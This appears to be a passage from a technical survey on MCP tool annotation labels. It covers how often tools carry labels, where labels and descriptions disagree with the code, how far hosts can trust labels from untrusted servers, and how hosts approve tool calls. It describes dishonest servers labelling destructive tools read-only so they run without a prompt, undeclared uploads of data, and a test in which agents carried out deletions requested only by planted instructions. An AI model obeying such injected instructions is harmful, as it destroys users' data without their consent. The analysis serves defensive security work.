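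Labels can still help if somebody applies a rule to the whole set of tools. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's suggestion to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take an action that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. Kellogg marked about 200 tools by his own criteria, using a spreadsheet and a language model. The person who assembled the tools therefore chose the labels and, unlike the tools' developers, knew which tools would be combined.

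### Labelling for the worst case

An author who can't know the customers' rules could still allow for them, by choosing labels that stay true whatever an administrator does. If W(t, c) is the set of fluents that a call to tool t may change under configuration c, a declaration that is safe for every customer has to cover the union of these sets over all possible configurations:

W(t) = ⋃ W(t, c)

An automation rule can connect almost anything to almost anything, so for a tool that writes, this union contains almost every fluent.

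If the tracker's labels also covered indirect effects, `add_comment` would be destructive, because a comment may trigger a rule that reopens an issue and overwrites its status. `close_issue` and `delete_project` would no longer be safely repeatable, because repeating either may send a second email. All three would be open-world, because any of them may set off a webhook that reaches an outside company. The three tools would then have the same four values, which are also the defaults, so a host would learn no more from the labels than if they were left out.

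Tools that only read are affected too. `get_issue` would lose its read-only label because of the notifications, leaving 8 of the original 16 frame facts. If some customer might want an alert when someone runs an unusual number of searches, `search_issues` would also lose its label, no frame facts would remain, and the host would have to ask the user about every call or about none.

As a compromise, the author could declare the effects of built-in features that many customers switch on, such as email notifications, and ignore the rules that customers write themselves. In the company with the busy administrator, the corrected write sets would then avoid the four false facts about inboxes, but not the three about billing, files and the calendar. In a company that has switched notifications off, four true facts would be missing. This convention seems sensible for most products, and it would be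 more useful if authors stated that they were following it. But with one declaration for all customers, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

### What the open-world label adds

Someone might reply that MCP already has a warning for this purpose in `openWorldHint: true`, since everybody knows that external entities do unpredictable things.

The open-world warning gives a host a reason to check a tool's output, and it can also help the host guard against risky combinations of tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that a host could detect when a session mixes closed-world tools that read data with open-world tools that communicate. They also suggest that a host could block open-world tools once the agent has read private data, though it would need another source to identify which data is private.

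However, the open-world label is a poor guide to indirect effects, which can occur entirely inside one system. In Gupta and colleagues' example, all the changes to clearances and equipment take place inside one company's system, so the assignment tool could truthfully be labelled closed-world. A host that relied on the label would then treat the tool as having no surprising effects. Conversely, a web search is open-world, but it usually sets off nothing the user would notice.

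Even when the label is present and appropriate, as on `send_offer`, it doesn't identify the outside party or the fluents that party can change. It also doesn't indicate whether a reaction is likely, how soon it might come or whether anyone could reverse it. An agent that heeded the warning would have to recheck every fact it cared about after the call, just as it would after calling a tool with no labels.

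## How many tools are labelled, and how well declarations match code

A label can replace frame axioms only if the tool's author has written one and it is true. Researchers published several counts of labels in 2026 but have done much less to check the labels against code.

### Counting labels

The largest count comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, the paper with the catalogue of eight anomalies. On July 27, 2026, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry, a public list of 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half of the servers because these had no remote address, and studying them would have meant running their code. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

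Of these tools, 74.0 percent had at least one of the four labels and 61.7 percent had all four. However, one publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 45.0 percent of the tools and gave them all four labels. Among the remaining tools, only 52.8 percent had any label and 30.3 percent had all four. The most common combination in the full census was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appeared on 39.9 percent of tools. Without pipeworx-io, that combination appeared on only 7.3 percent, and it was most common for tools to have no labels.

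The published figures imply that between 26.0 and 41.1 percent of tools outside pipeworx-io have `readOnlyHint: true`, the only label that yields full frame axioms. The lower bound is the share of tools that combine it with a `destructiveHint`, which then has no meaning. The upper bound is the 52.8 percent of tools with any label, minus the 11.7 percent whose `destructiveHint` does apply and which therefore aren't labelled read-only. For the remaining 59 to 74 percent of tools, an agent would get no full frame axioms even if every label were accurate.

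In the full census, only 12.9 percent of tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and only 3.1 percent have one set to true, which marks the tool as destructive. Excluding pipeworx-io hardly changes either figure. But a tool with no labels also counts as destructive by default, and 26.0 percent of tools have none. If users called all tools equally often, a host that warned about every tool that counts as destructive would therefore show at least eight warnings caused by the default for every one caused by an author's label.

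*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers servers that run on the user's own machine, which the census had left out. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 such servers published on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and tried once to start each of them, without repairing anything or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no labels. On 72 servers every tool had a label, and on 122 none did (one server had no tools). An earlier run had found four partly labelled servers, so Afsar doesn't treat this all-or-nothing pattern as absolute.

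*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer labels. It covered 100 MCP projects on GitHub, selected by number of stars, and only 325 of their 1,856 tools had an annotations field. The number with one of the four labels may be even lower, because this field can contain only a display title.

| Count | Servers | Tools | Tools with annotations |
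|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all | 4,838 remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without pipeworx-io | 3,564 remote servers | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | 195 npm servers from a random draw | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 17.5% |

### Why the counts differ

The studies cover different kinds of server. People who run a remote service may pay more attention to labels than those who publish a package, though none of the studies tests this. Popularity doesn't explain the differences, because the two samples of well-known servers give opposite results. Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of popular ones and reference servers, which serve as examples for other developers. Sixteen started, and 58.5 percent of their tools had labels, well above the share in the random draw. Afsar attributes this to reference servers,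 which have labels and are common in hand-picked samples. The GitHub projects were popular too, but they had the fewest labels. Projects take time to collect stars, so some of these may date from before March 2025, when MCP introduced the labels.

The samples are also effectively smaller than their tool counts suggest. If each server's author labels either every tool or none, the 2,766 tools in Afsar's sample represent only 194 separate decisions, one per server. The largest server has 300 tools, so one developer's decision could move the result by nearly 11 percentage points. Of the servers, 63 percent had no labels.

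Even the census covers only a small share of existing tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code of projects listed on 17 marketplaces, more than 13 times as many as in the census. About half seems a reasonable guess for the share of tools with any label, but the true share could be much lower. For someone connecting a particular server, the average matters less than whether that server's author used any labels.

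### Descriptions that leave out effects

Trofimov and Novikov read what servers declare and did not examine the code behind it. The most detailed comparison with code concerns the tools' descriptions instead of their labels. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, distinguish what a tool is for, its functionality Φ, from what it does to its environment, its effects Ψ. Each has a claimed version, which comes from the description, and an actual version, which comes from the code. A tool is inconsistent if

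(Φclaim ≠ Φact) ∨ (Ψact ⊈ Ψclaim)

The condition on effects is the same as the rule for a write set. A tool may have fewer effects than it claims, but none that it doesn't claim. The condition on functionality is stricter, because a tool also fails it by doing less than it claims. For example, a tool fails if it claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones. The user may then miss a file, but no frame axiom becomes false.

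Shi, Zhang and colleagues divide undeclared effects into three kinds:

- **State mutation:** the tool changes stored data or settings. This would make `readOnlyHint: true` false.
- **Data leakage:** the tool sends sensitive data to an outside party. This would make `openWorldHint: false` false.
- **Resource overconsumption:** the tool uses far more computing power or storage than its description suggests. The labels mostly don't cover this.

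Their program, DCIChecker, analyses servers written in Python. For each tool, it collects the description, the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and the project functions it calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares the description with the code twice, once to check whether they agree and once to look for conflicts. If the two answers differ, the model compares the arguments for each and gives a final answer.

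The double check is necessary because the wording of the question affects the model's answer. On real tools, asking only about agreement found 47 percent of the inconsistencies. Asking only about conflicts found all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false.

To measure the checker's accuracy, two of the researchers reviewed 400 of its verdicts, half "consistent" and half "inconsistent". Eight of the 200 tools flagged as inconsistent were in fact consistent, and five of the 200 marked consistent were inconsistent. Precision was therefore 96.00 percent (192 of the 200 flagged tools were inconsistent), and recall was 97.46 percent (the checker flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools).

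The precision should carry over to the full collection, but the recall probably doesn't. The sample had equal numbers of both verdicts, while "consistent" was about eight times as common in the full collection. If 2.5 percent of the 15,123 "consistent" verdicts were wrong, as in the sample, the checker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and its recall was closer to 83 percent. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five errors.

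The full collection had 17,030 usable pairs of a description and its code, from about 2,000 servers. DCIChecker found 1,907 of them inconsistent, or 11.2 percent. The most common problem, in 35.4 percent of the inconsistent pairs, was that the code didn't do something the description said it did. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8 percent of the inconsistent pairs, or about 2.8 percent of all pairs. The true share of tools with undeclared effects is probably higher, because the breakdown counts each case only under its main problem.

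One tool is described as saving generated server code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions so that every user of the computer can run it. Another is described as converting a "local" PDF to text, but it uploads the document to an outside service. A third sends a document to a text-extraction service and returns the text, but it also leaves a file of intermediate results on the disk after each call.

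Shi, Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether labels were accurate, so their 2.8 percent can't serve as an error rate for labels. The correct label for the file saver is `readOnlyHint: false` whether or not it changes permissions, so its label could be true even though its description left something out. The third tool is more likely to have a false label. A developer who thought of it as a way to extract text from a document might well mark it read-only, and a host would then let it write files without asking.

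Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had earlier compared the documentation of 10,240 whole servers with their code. In about 13 percent of the servers, fewer than 80 percent of the code's functions matched the documentation. For example, one server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, but its code contained an undocumented function, `updateUser`, that changes user information. Severe mismatches were rare among very popular servers.

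### Comparing the labels with code

*When Neither Side Confirms* comes closest to testing the labels themselves, and covers tools that can do something hard to undo. Its sample contains 1,000 repositories from the official registry: the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. A simple program flagged tools that might be destructive, two language models reviewed the code of a sample of these, and a third settled disagreements. The models classified 269 tools as destructive.

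From these and a separate check for tools the program had missed, the study estimates that 70 percent of destructive tools (95 percent confidence interval 43 to 88 percent) have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step. Another 20 percent have the label but no confirmation step. A missing label isn't a false one, because a tool without the label counts as destructive by default.

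Some destructive tools have labels that make them look safe. If every host asked the user before each call unless the tool had `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`, about 5.4 percent of the flagged destructive tools would still run without approval, according to the study. Including the tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent.

Not all of these labels are wrong by MCP's own definition, under which sending an email can count as additive. People also disagree about less obvious cases. Two human annotators reviewed 60 tools, felt sure about 56, and disagreed with the language models on five of those. They considered all five actions reversible or harmless. One of them was renaming a project, which is arguably destructive under the specification's definition.

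A host deciding whether to trust a label needs the reverse figure, which is how many of the tools labelled safe are actually destructive. The two studies together allow a rough estimate:

1. In 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, 319 of 1,519 tools were destructive, or about 21 in every 100.
2. If a tenth of those have a safe label, about 2 in every 100 tools are destructive but labelled safe.
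3. By Trofimov and Novikov's figures, between 35 and 50 in every 100 tools outside pipeworx-io are labelled either read-only or non-destructive.
4. So about one safe label in twenty is on a destructive tool.

This estimate combines two samples and uses the study's broad definition of "destructive", so it could easily be off by a factor of two. If it is about right, a host could show fewer confirmation prompts by relying on the labels, but an agent with forty tools labelled safe would have about two that can do something hard to undo.

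### Tools that change after approval

A label may stop being true after the user approves the tool. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the registry's full version history in August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1 percent of these had changed their description, software packages or remote address between versions. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. In 370 cases, the server's remote address moved to a different machine under the same registry name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine moves, but the registry record doesn't distinguish a move from a takeover.

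Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed on the day they were published.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change in the same registry. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of servers changed anything in their registry record and only 3.3 percent changed their description. The two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest, because Kraishan's 51.1 percent covers only servers with more than one version. As a share of all servers, it is 21 percent, close to the 19.1 percent that Bharti measured over 89 days. Bharti also found that three quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of all changes.

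Neither study could detect a label change, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. An author could add automatic archiving to `list_overdue_issues`, keep its read-only label, and leave the registry record unchanged.

Individual tools change a lot over a server's lifetime. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and dropped 22.1 percent, so fewer than half survived unchanged. Rewritten descriptions were among the most common changes.

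A tool's behavior can also change without a new version. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Such drift can be normal, since one of the seven tools reports current conditions. The test compares responses, so it wouldn't detect a new side effect that leaves the response unchanged.

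A host can fetch the tool list again and compare its labels with those the user approved. This would reveal a changed label, but not changed code behind the same label.

### Honest causes of wrong declarations

Some wrong declarations are deliberate, but many have ordinary causes, such as copying. The census figures imply that about four fifths of pipeworx-io's tools share one combination of labels, which Trofimov and Novikov call the publisher's template. A template can be right for every tool that uses it, but a mistake in it affects them all. *When Neither Side Confirms* gives an example of code with the same risk, in which a tool's label comes from a constant shared by several tools.

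Wrong descriptions cluster in a way that fits this explanation. In the collection that Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied, 8.27 percent of servers accounted for 60.3 percent of the inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared the server's most common type of inconsistency. The researchers suggest that shared templates and habits may be the reason. But in the census, 76.7 percent of servers with several tools and at least one label used more than one combination of labels, so many authors do distinguish between their tools.

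Declarations also go out of date. A developer who adds a feature has to remember to update the description and labels, and nothing in MCP fails if they forget. Outdated tests are easier to notice because they often stop passing.

Software libraries for building servers can also supply descriptions or labels that the developer didn't choose. If a developer gives no description, the official Python library uses the function's docstring, a comment at the top of the code that explains it to other programmers. The docstring may not mention that the function also writes a file, because programmers can see that in the code, but the agent receives only the docstring. If there is no docstring either, the tool has no description, which was true of 2,170 of the 19,200 tools that DCIChecker extracted. A library may also fill in default labels, as the Rust library does.

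More careful authors could avoid most of these mistakes, but not those caused by unclear definitions. Li, Ma and colleagues illustrate an undeclared effect with a tool that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the lookup. Whether that tool is read-only depends on what counts as its environment, so anyone checking its label against the code first has to define "environment".

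## What a label from an untrusted server is worth

Many wrong labels are careless mistakes, but an author can also lie, since nothing in MCP stops somebody from publishing a tool that deletes files and labelling it read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the review of the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

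The Model Context Protocol specification compromises by calling every label a hint and requiring hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to its maintainers, each host can then decide how much weight to give a label, based on what it knows about the server. The documentation for the protocol's C# library is closer to Hosmer's view, advising hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers. But the specification's page on tools has no test for whether a server is trusted, so a host that trusts every server its user connects could claim to comply with both texts.

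A server is untrusted when the host has no independent reason to rely on its author, who may be careful, careless or lying.

### When a label is evidence

The case for ignoring such labels has four steps:

1. A read-only label is evidence that a tool is harmless only if harmful tools are less likely to have it than harmless ones.
2. Writing the label costs nothing, and MCP has no step that checks it.
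3. An author who wants a harmful tool to run without a prompt gains by labelling it read-only.
4. Therefore, such an author will label harmful tools read-only at least as often as honest authors label harmless ones, and the label gives the host no reason to feel safer.

The first step follows from Bayes' rule. Let H mean that a tool is harmful, in the sense that it does something the user would have refused, and let R mean that it has a read-only label. Then the chance that a read-only tool is harmful is

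P(H | R) = P(R | H) P(H) / [P(R | H) P(H) + P(R | ¬H) P(¬H)]

If harmful and harmless tools are equally likely to have the label, P(R | H) and P(R | ¬H) cancel out, leaving P(H), the probability before anyone looked at the label that the tool is harmful.

Suppose there are 10,000 tools, of which 200 are harmful, and half of the 9,800 harmless ones have a read-only label. Careless authors put the label on 5 percent of their harmful tools, while dishonest authors put it on all of theirs. What the label is worth then depends on who wrote the 200 harmful tools:

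| Who wrote the harmful tools | Harmful tools labelled read-only | Chance that a read-only tool is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| careless authors wrote all 200 | 10 | 10 / 4,910 = 0.2% |
| careless authors wrote 160, dishonest authors 40 | 48 | 48 / 4,948 = 1.0% |
| dishonest authors wrote all 200 | 200 | 200 / 5,100 = 3.9% |

Before considering the label, the chance that a tool is harmful is 2 percent. If all the harmful tools come from careless authors, the label cuts that chance to a tenth of its value. If they all come from dishonest authors, the label nearly doubles it, because dishonest authors always include the label and honest ones often leave it out. Dishonest authors could label only half of their tools to blend in, and the chance would then stay at 2 percent.

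The mixed case seems the most realistic. In that case the label halves the risk, but the harmful tools it screens out all come from careless authors. Dishonest authors wrote a fifth of all harmful tools but 40 of the 48 harmful tools labeled read-only.

So the fourth step holds for dishonest authors but not for a whole registry. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. Such a message can still be informative if the sender and receiver want the same thing, and most people who publish a server presumably want it to work well for its users. The rough estimate from the registry studies is consistent with this. About 21 in 100 tools overall could do something hard to undo, compared with about 5 in 100 of the tools labelled safe.

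It would be risky to rely on that average for long, though. It comes from a period when few hosts acted on the labels, so authors gained very little by lying. If more hosts start to skip prompts for read-only tools, authors will gain more from false labels, which will probably become more common. The average is also weak evidence about a particular server that a stranger has just recommended by email.

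A label is worth more if the developer faces consequences for a false one. OpenAI requires developers who submit an app to ChatGPT to label its tools correctly, and its rules define a read-only tool as one that doesn't change anything "outside of ChatGPT". That is a clearer standard for reviewers than "environment", which the specification leaves undefined. A developer who mislabels a tool presumably risks rejection, so the label is about as reliable as OpenAI's review.

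### Warnings and reassurances

Each label has a reassuring value (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent or closed-world) and a warning value. A host can safely act on a warning from anyone, because if a stranger labels a harmless tool destructive, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question. If the host acts on a false reassurance, the user can lose files. Dishonest authors also have little to gain from false warnings, except perhaps to wear users out until they approve everything.

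According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, always requires approval for a tool with a destructive label, even if the tool also has a read-only label. Under the specification, `destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool, so a host could treat that combination as harmless. When two labels contradict each other, it seems wiser to go by the worse one, as Codex does.

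Only the reassuring values rule out changes, so an agent has to trust the server to get any frame facts from its labels. The warning values require no trust, but they rule out nothing and are already the defaults. A host that follows the defaults and disregards reassurances from untrusted servers therefore treats their labelled tools the same as unlabelled ones. If the issue tracker with five tools came from an untrusted server, its labels would yield no frame facts instead of 16.

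### When to skip the question

A host doesn't need certainty to run a tool without asking, because asking has a cost too. Let p be the chance that a call does harm, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking. If the user would refuse every harmful call, the host should skip the question when

p × L < c

The break-even chance is c / L. Suppose reading and answering a prompt takes ten seconds, which costs 10 cents at a wage of $36 an hour, and the possible harm is an overwritten issue that would take $20 of work to restore. The break-even chance is then 0.10 / 20, or 0.5 percent.

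These figures assume that a harmful tool does harm on every call. If careless authors wrote all the harmful tools, a tool labeled read-only has a 0.2 percent chance of doing harm and an expected loss of 4 cents, so the host should skip the question. The expected loss is 19 cents in the mixed case and 78 cents if dishonest authors wrote all the harmful tools, so the host should ask in both. If the harm were the loss of a project worth $10,000, the host should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in 100,000. The chance is far higher than that in all three cases, so the host should ask in each.

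The size of the loss also depends on whether the tool's author is careless or dishonest, because a dishonest author can choose which damage to do. Using the same $20 loss for both understates the case for asking when some authors may be dishonest.

People don't refuse every harmful call, though. If the user catches only a fraction q of them, the condition for skipping becomes p × q × L < c. If the user catches half, the break-even chance rises to 1 percent, almost exactly the risk in the mixed case.

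Against a dishonest server, q may be close to zero. The server supplies the tool name shown in the prompt, and a user who sees a request to run `list_overdue_issues` has no reason to refuse. The arguments are more informative because the model wrote them. The specification recommends showing them to the user before the call so that the user can notice private data that would be sent to the server, but the user still can't tell from them what the server will do. Prompts work better when a tool does exactly what its name suggests but the model shouldn't have called it.

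The same rule applies when an agent decides whether to keep an old fact after a call. Here p is the chance that the call changed the fact, c is the cost of looking it up again and L is the cost of relying on it when it's out of date. If a lookup costs one cent and a wrong status in the manager's report costs $10 to correct, the agent should look again whenever p is above 0.1 percent. Since a lookup costs much less than interrupting a person, a label has to be more reliable to justify skipping the lookup. However, looking again protects only against mistakes, because a dishonest server can return a false status as easily as a false label.

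### What hosts do by default

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Junwei Yao and colleagues studied hosts as well as tools. They assumed that servers are honest but that a model may call a tool its user didn't intend, either because it misread the task or because an attacker planted an instruction in something it read. An AI coding agent read the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building agents, to find out what happens by default before an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from a different company, independently checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

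| What happens before an ordinary call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| the host asks the user | 7 |
| the host decides from the labels (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| a language model decides (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| no approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs. Twelve of the SDKs have an approval option or let developers add their own check, but they leave the decision to the developer. Codex CLI asks the user unless a tool is labelled non-destructive and also either read-only or closed-world. VS Code, one of the seven that ask, makes an exception for tools labelled read-only.

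A destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, because each host either asked for approval regardless of the label or never asked. Hosmer advises ignoring the labels and applying the cautious defaults. Most hosts do only the first, and run whatever the model requests.

Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether anyone would have to approve the call, weighting the tools to represent the registry. No one had to in 60.7 percent of the pairs with applications and 74.9 percent of all pairs. These figures depend heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5 percent. In live tests with four of the SDKs, four of five low-cost models carried out a deletion requested only by a planted instruction, in 479 of 960 runs.

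When a host doesn't ask the user for approval, the server rarely does so instead. A server can ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. If every host relayed these questions, the share of application pairs without approval would fall only from 60.7 to 56.7 percent, because few destructive tools use elicitation. Some server developers expect the host to ask for approval. One server, which controls the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions.

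A stricter design would make every destructive tool refuse to run unless the user had approved the call through its server. This would prevent unapproved calls, but 71.0 percent of the application pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts can't relay the server's request for approval. The server would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host, because it couldn't detect that approval.

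*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), a larger study, found a similar result. It used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of those that could be classified, 37.2 percent have a step that holds a call until the user approves it. Eight of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications, or 32 percent, have a rule-based approval step that is on by default. The figures measure slightly different things, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code and didn't test whether a new user would encounter it.

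Lists that switch servers or tools on and off in advance were much more common, at 77.2 percent. With such a list, the user decides about a tool once and the model can then call it any number of times. A fifth of the applications had neither a list nor an approval step.

### The price in prompts

Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host asked for the user's approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of application pairs without approval would drop from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools with safe labels.

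The improvement would come from asking about every tool without a safe label, whether its author had labelled it destructive or left the labels out. A host could catch even more destructive calls by asking about every call. The labels reduce the number of prompts, but not by much for the tools in this study. Hosts would still ask in 82.6 percent of the application pairs with harmless tools, compared with 32.5 percent today. Compared with asking about every call, using the labels would avoid about 17 in every 100 prompts for harmless tools and let about 5 in every 100 destructive calls through.

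The comparison probably makes that trade look worse than it would be in everyday use. Its harmless tools are ones the program had flagged as possibly destructive, for example because of a verb in the name. Ordinary lookup tools are more likely to have a read-only label, and safe labels were much more common in the census of remote servers.

More prompts may also make people read each one less carefully, and the study measures only whether someone has to decide. A person now has to approve the call in about 35 percent of the application pairs with destructive tools, and under the new rule that would rise to about 94 percent. Roughly, then, the new rule would stop more unwanted calls overall unless users became less than about 37 percent as likely as they are now to catch one when prompted.

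ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets people connect servers of their own choice, treats every tool without a read-only label as one that writes, and asks for approval before running it. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that ChatGPT had started to ask about their read-only tools too. One called it "really tedious" to keep approving harmless queries. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, users can have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, but should do this only if they know and trust the application. The tools covered by that approval can then write repeatedly without another prompt.

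A host could also skip prompts only for tools labelled read-only and still prompt for those labelled non-destructive. Yao and colleagues point out that this would catch destructive tools with a false `destructiveHint: false`, but users would see more prompts.

### What labels are still good for

The Model Context Protocol maintainers agree that a read-only label from an untrusted server "isn't actionable", because skipping a confirmation prompt makes sense only if the host trusts the label. They defend labels mainly for other uses.

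Labels are most trustworthy when a company runs its own servers. The company knows who wrote the labels, and those people have no reason to lie, so the remaining risk is close to the one in the example with only careless authors. Even well-meaning developers leave out effects, however. Codex's "writes" permission mode runs tools labelled read-only without asking. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive*, notes that this mode doesn't check whether the label is true. He advises companies to combine it with a list of approved servers, automated review and a sandbox.

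Labels can also help people understand a tool before they use it. The maintainers argue that a title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. Hosmer's objection to titles seems stronger than they allow, because a person deciding whether to approve a call relies on the name in the prompt. A dishonest author could give a deletion tool the title "List issues", and a "read-only" badge beside it would make the deception more convincing.

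Hosts have rarely shown labels to users. In March 2026 the maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by label or showed labels in approval prompts, although the developers on OpenAI's forum mention a "write" badge in the details of ChatGPT's prompts. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on.

A company can also feed labels into a policy engine, a program that checks every call against the company's rules, such as the rule against using open-world tools once the agent has read private data. The maintainers think the labels needn't be fully trustworthy if the engine compares them with other signals, but this works only if those signals come from a different source. The same author usually writes a tool's name, description and label, and a dishonest author will make them agree. The permissions the company has granted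 to the server and a review of the server's code are better evidence.

Disagreement between the signals is informative even when one author wrote them all. If `delete_project` has a read-only label, somebody has made a mistake or is lying, and the host should ask the user or block the tool. If a host uses labels from untrusted servers only to find such conflicts, the labels can make it more cautious but never less.

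The maintainers also distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. If an annotation is valuable only when it's true, they think it should be a contract enforced by the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. A frame axiom clearly belongs with contracts because it's a premise in a deduction, and an agent that reasons correctly from a false premise can still reach false conclusions. An agent that keeps 500 old facts because of one read-only label is therefore treating a hint as a contract.

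By this test, `readOnlyHint` arguably shouldn't have been a hint, since its main use is to skip a prompt. The maintainers would presumably reply that hints can be useful even if some servers get them wrong. The break-even rule supports that view when the server's author is probably honest and the possible loss is small.

### Installation as a sign of trust

According to the maintainers, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted. This is defensible for a server that runs on the user's own machine, because it is an ordinary program, often with access to everything the user can open. If its author is dishonest, it can delete files as soon as it starts, without waiting for a tool call. False labels add little to that danger. The user's only real chance to avoid it is when deciding whether to install the server, since confirmation prompts do little to help afterwards.

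Installation is also some evidence that a server's author is honest. People presumably avoid servers that look suspicious, so dishonest authors should be rarer among installed servers than in the registry as a whole.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes a formal check before a host accepts a server, points out that accepting a server means accepting every tool it offers, including any it adds later. A remote server's security certificate confirms only that the host has reached the right address, and a criminal's website can have a valid certificate too. MCP also has no field for how sensitive the data sent to a server may be. A manager may be happy for an issue tracker to receive bug reports but not salaries, and installing it doesn't record that difference.

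Installation also doesn't distinguish between the tools on one server. If the manager trusts the tracker's author, that trust applies equally to `get_issue` and `delete_project`, but the manager would still want a prompt before the agent deletes a project. Labels are most useful here, because an author the user has good reason to trust can point out which tools need care. A host that treats installation as a sign of trust therefore has good reason to read the labels, yet most of the hosts Yao and colleagues examined run both tools without asking.

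## Richer declarations, checked declarations and enforcement

The four labels don't specify which facts a call may change, they miss indirect effects, and some are false. Developers have proposed remedies for each problem, but few of the remedies help with all three.

### Proposals for new labels

Changes to MCP start as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In April 2026, the *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of MCP's interest group on labels, counted six SEPs that would change the labels. It listed four for discussion, all of them drafts. The July 2026 version of the protocol still has the original four labels.

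SEP-1984 proposes a larger set of labels for company governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft that it wasn't clear how the labels would change a host's behavior. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes two candidate labels with a more obvious use. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, since `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish these from tools that bring outside text in. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

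SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would put labels on the data that a call returns as well as on the tool. A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and add an attribution. It could also mark each item in a list of search results separately. The host would then carry these marks through the session. If s is the session's sensitivity so far, b one of its yes-or-no marks and A its set of attributions, a new result r updates them like this:

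s′ = max(s, s_r)  b′ = b ∨ b_r  A′ = A ∪ A_r

Suppose the project manager's agent reads bug reports from strangers and then a file of salaries. The session is now open-world, private and highly sensitive, so a host could address the risk from combining tools by refusing to let the agent post anything in public. But none of the three values ever goes down, so the host would also refuse a harmless public comment about issue 12 an hour later. Starting a new session resets the values, but the agent then loses the facts it had gathered. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 has submitted a Python implementation of the proposal in which servers can also declare where data comes from and goes to.

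SEP-1862, the proposal for labels that depend on a call's arguments, would have the server return a complete tool definition for the intended call. Morrow chose this design so that the same exchange could later carry other information, such as the call's cost. The ordinary tool list would still give the worst-case labels. If a call to the tracker's `run_query` tool only counts open issues, an accurate label could recover all eight frame facts. For `close_issue`, the label would recover none, because the server would still return "destructive" without specifying what the call overwrites.

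Per-call answers could also reflect some indirect effects. The tracker's server could check whether a customer has switched on notifications and drop the read-only label from `get_issue` only for customers who have. It couldn't do this for rules in systems it can't access. Per-call answers also reduce privacy, because the server receives the arguments before the user has approved the call. If the arguments contain a password, the server receives it even if the user then rejects the call.

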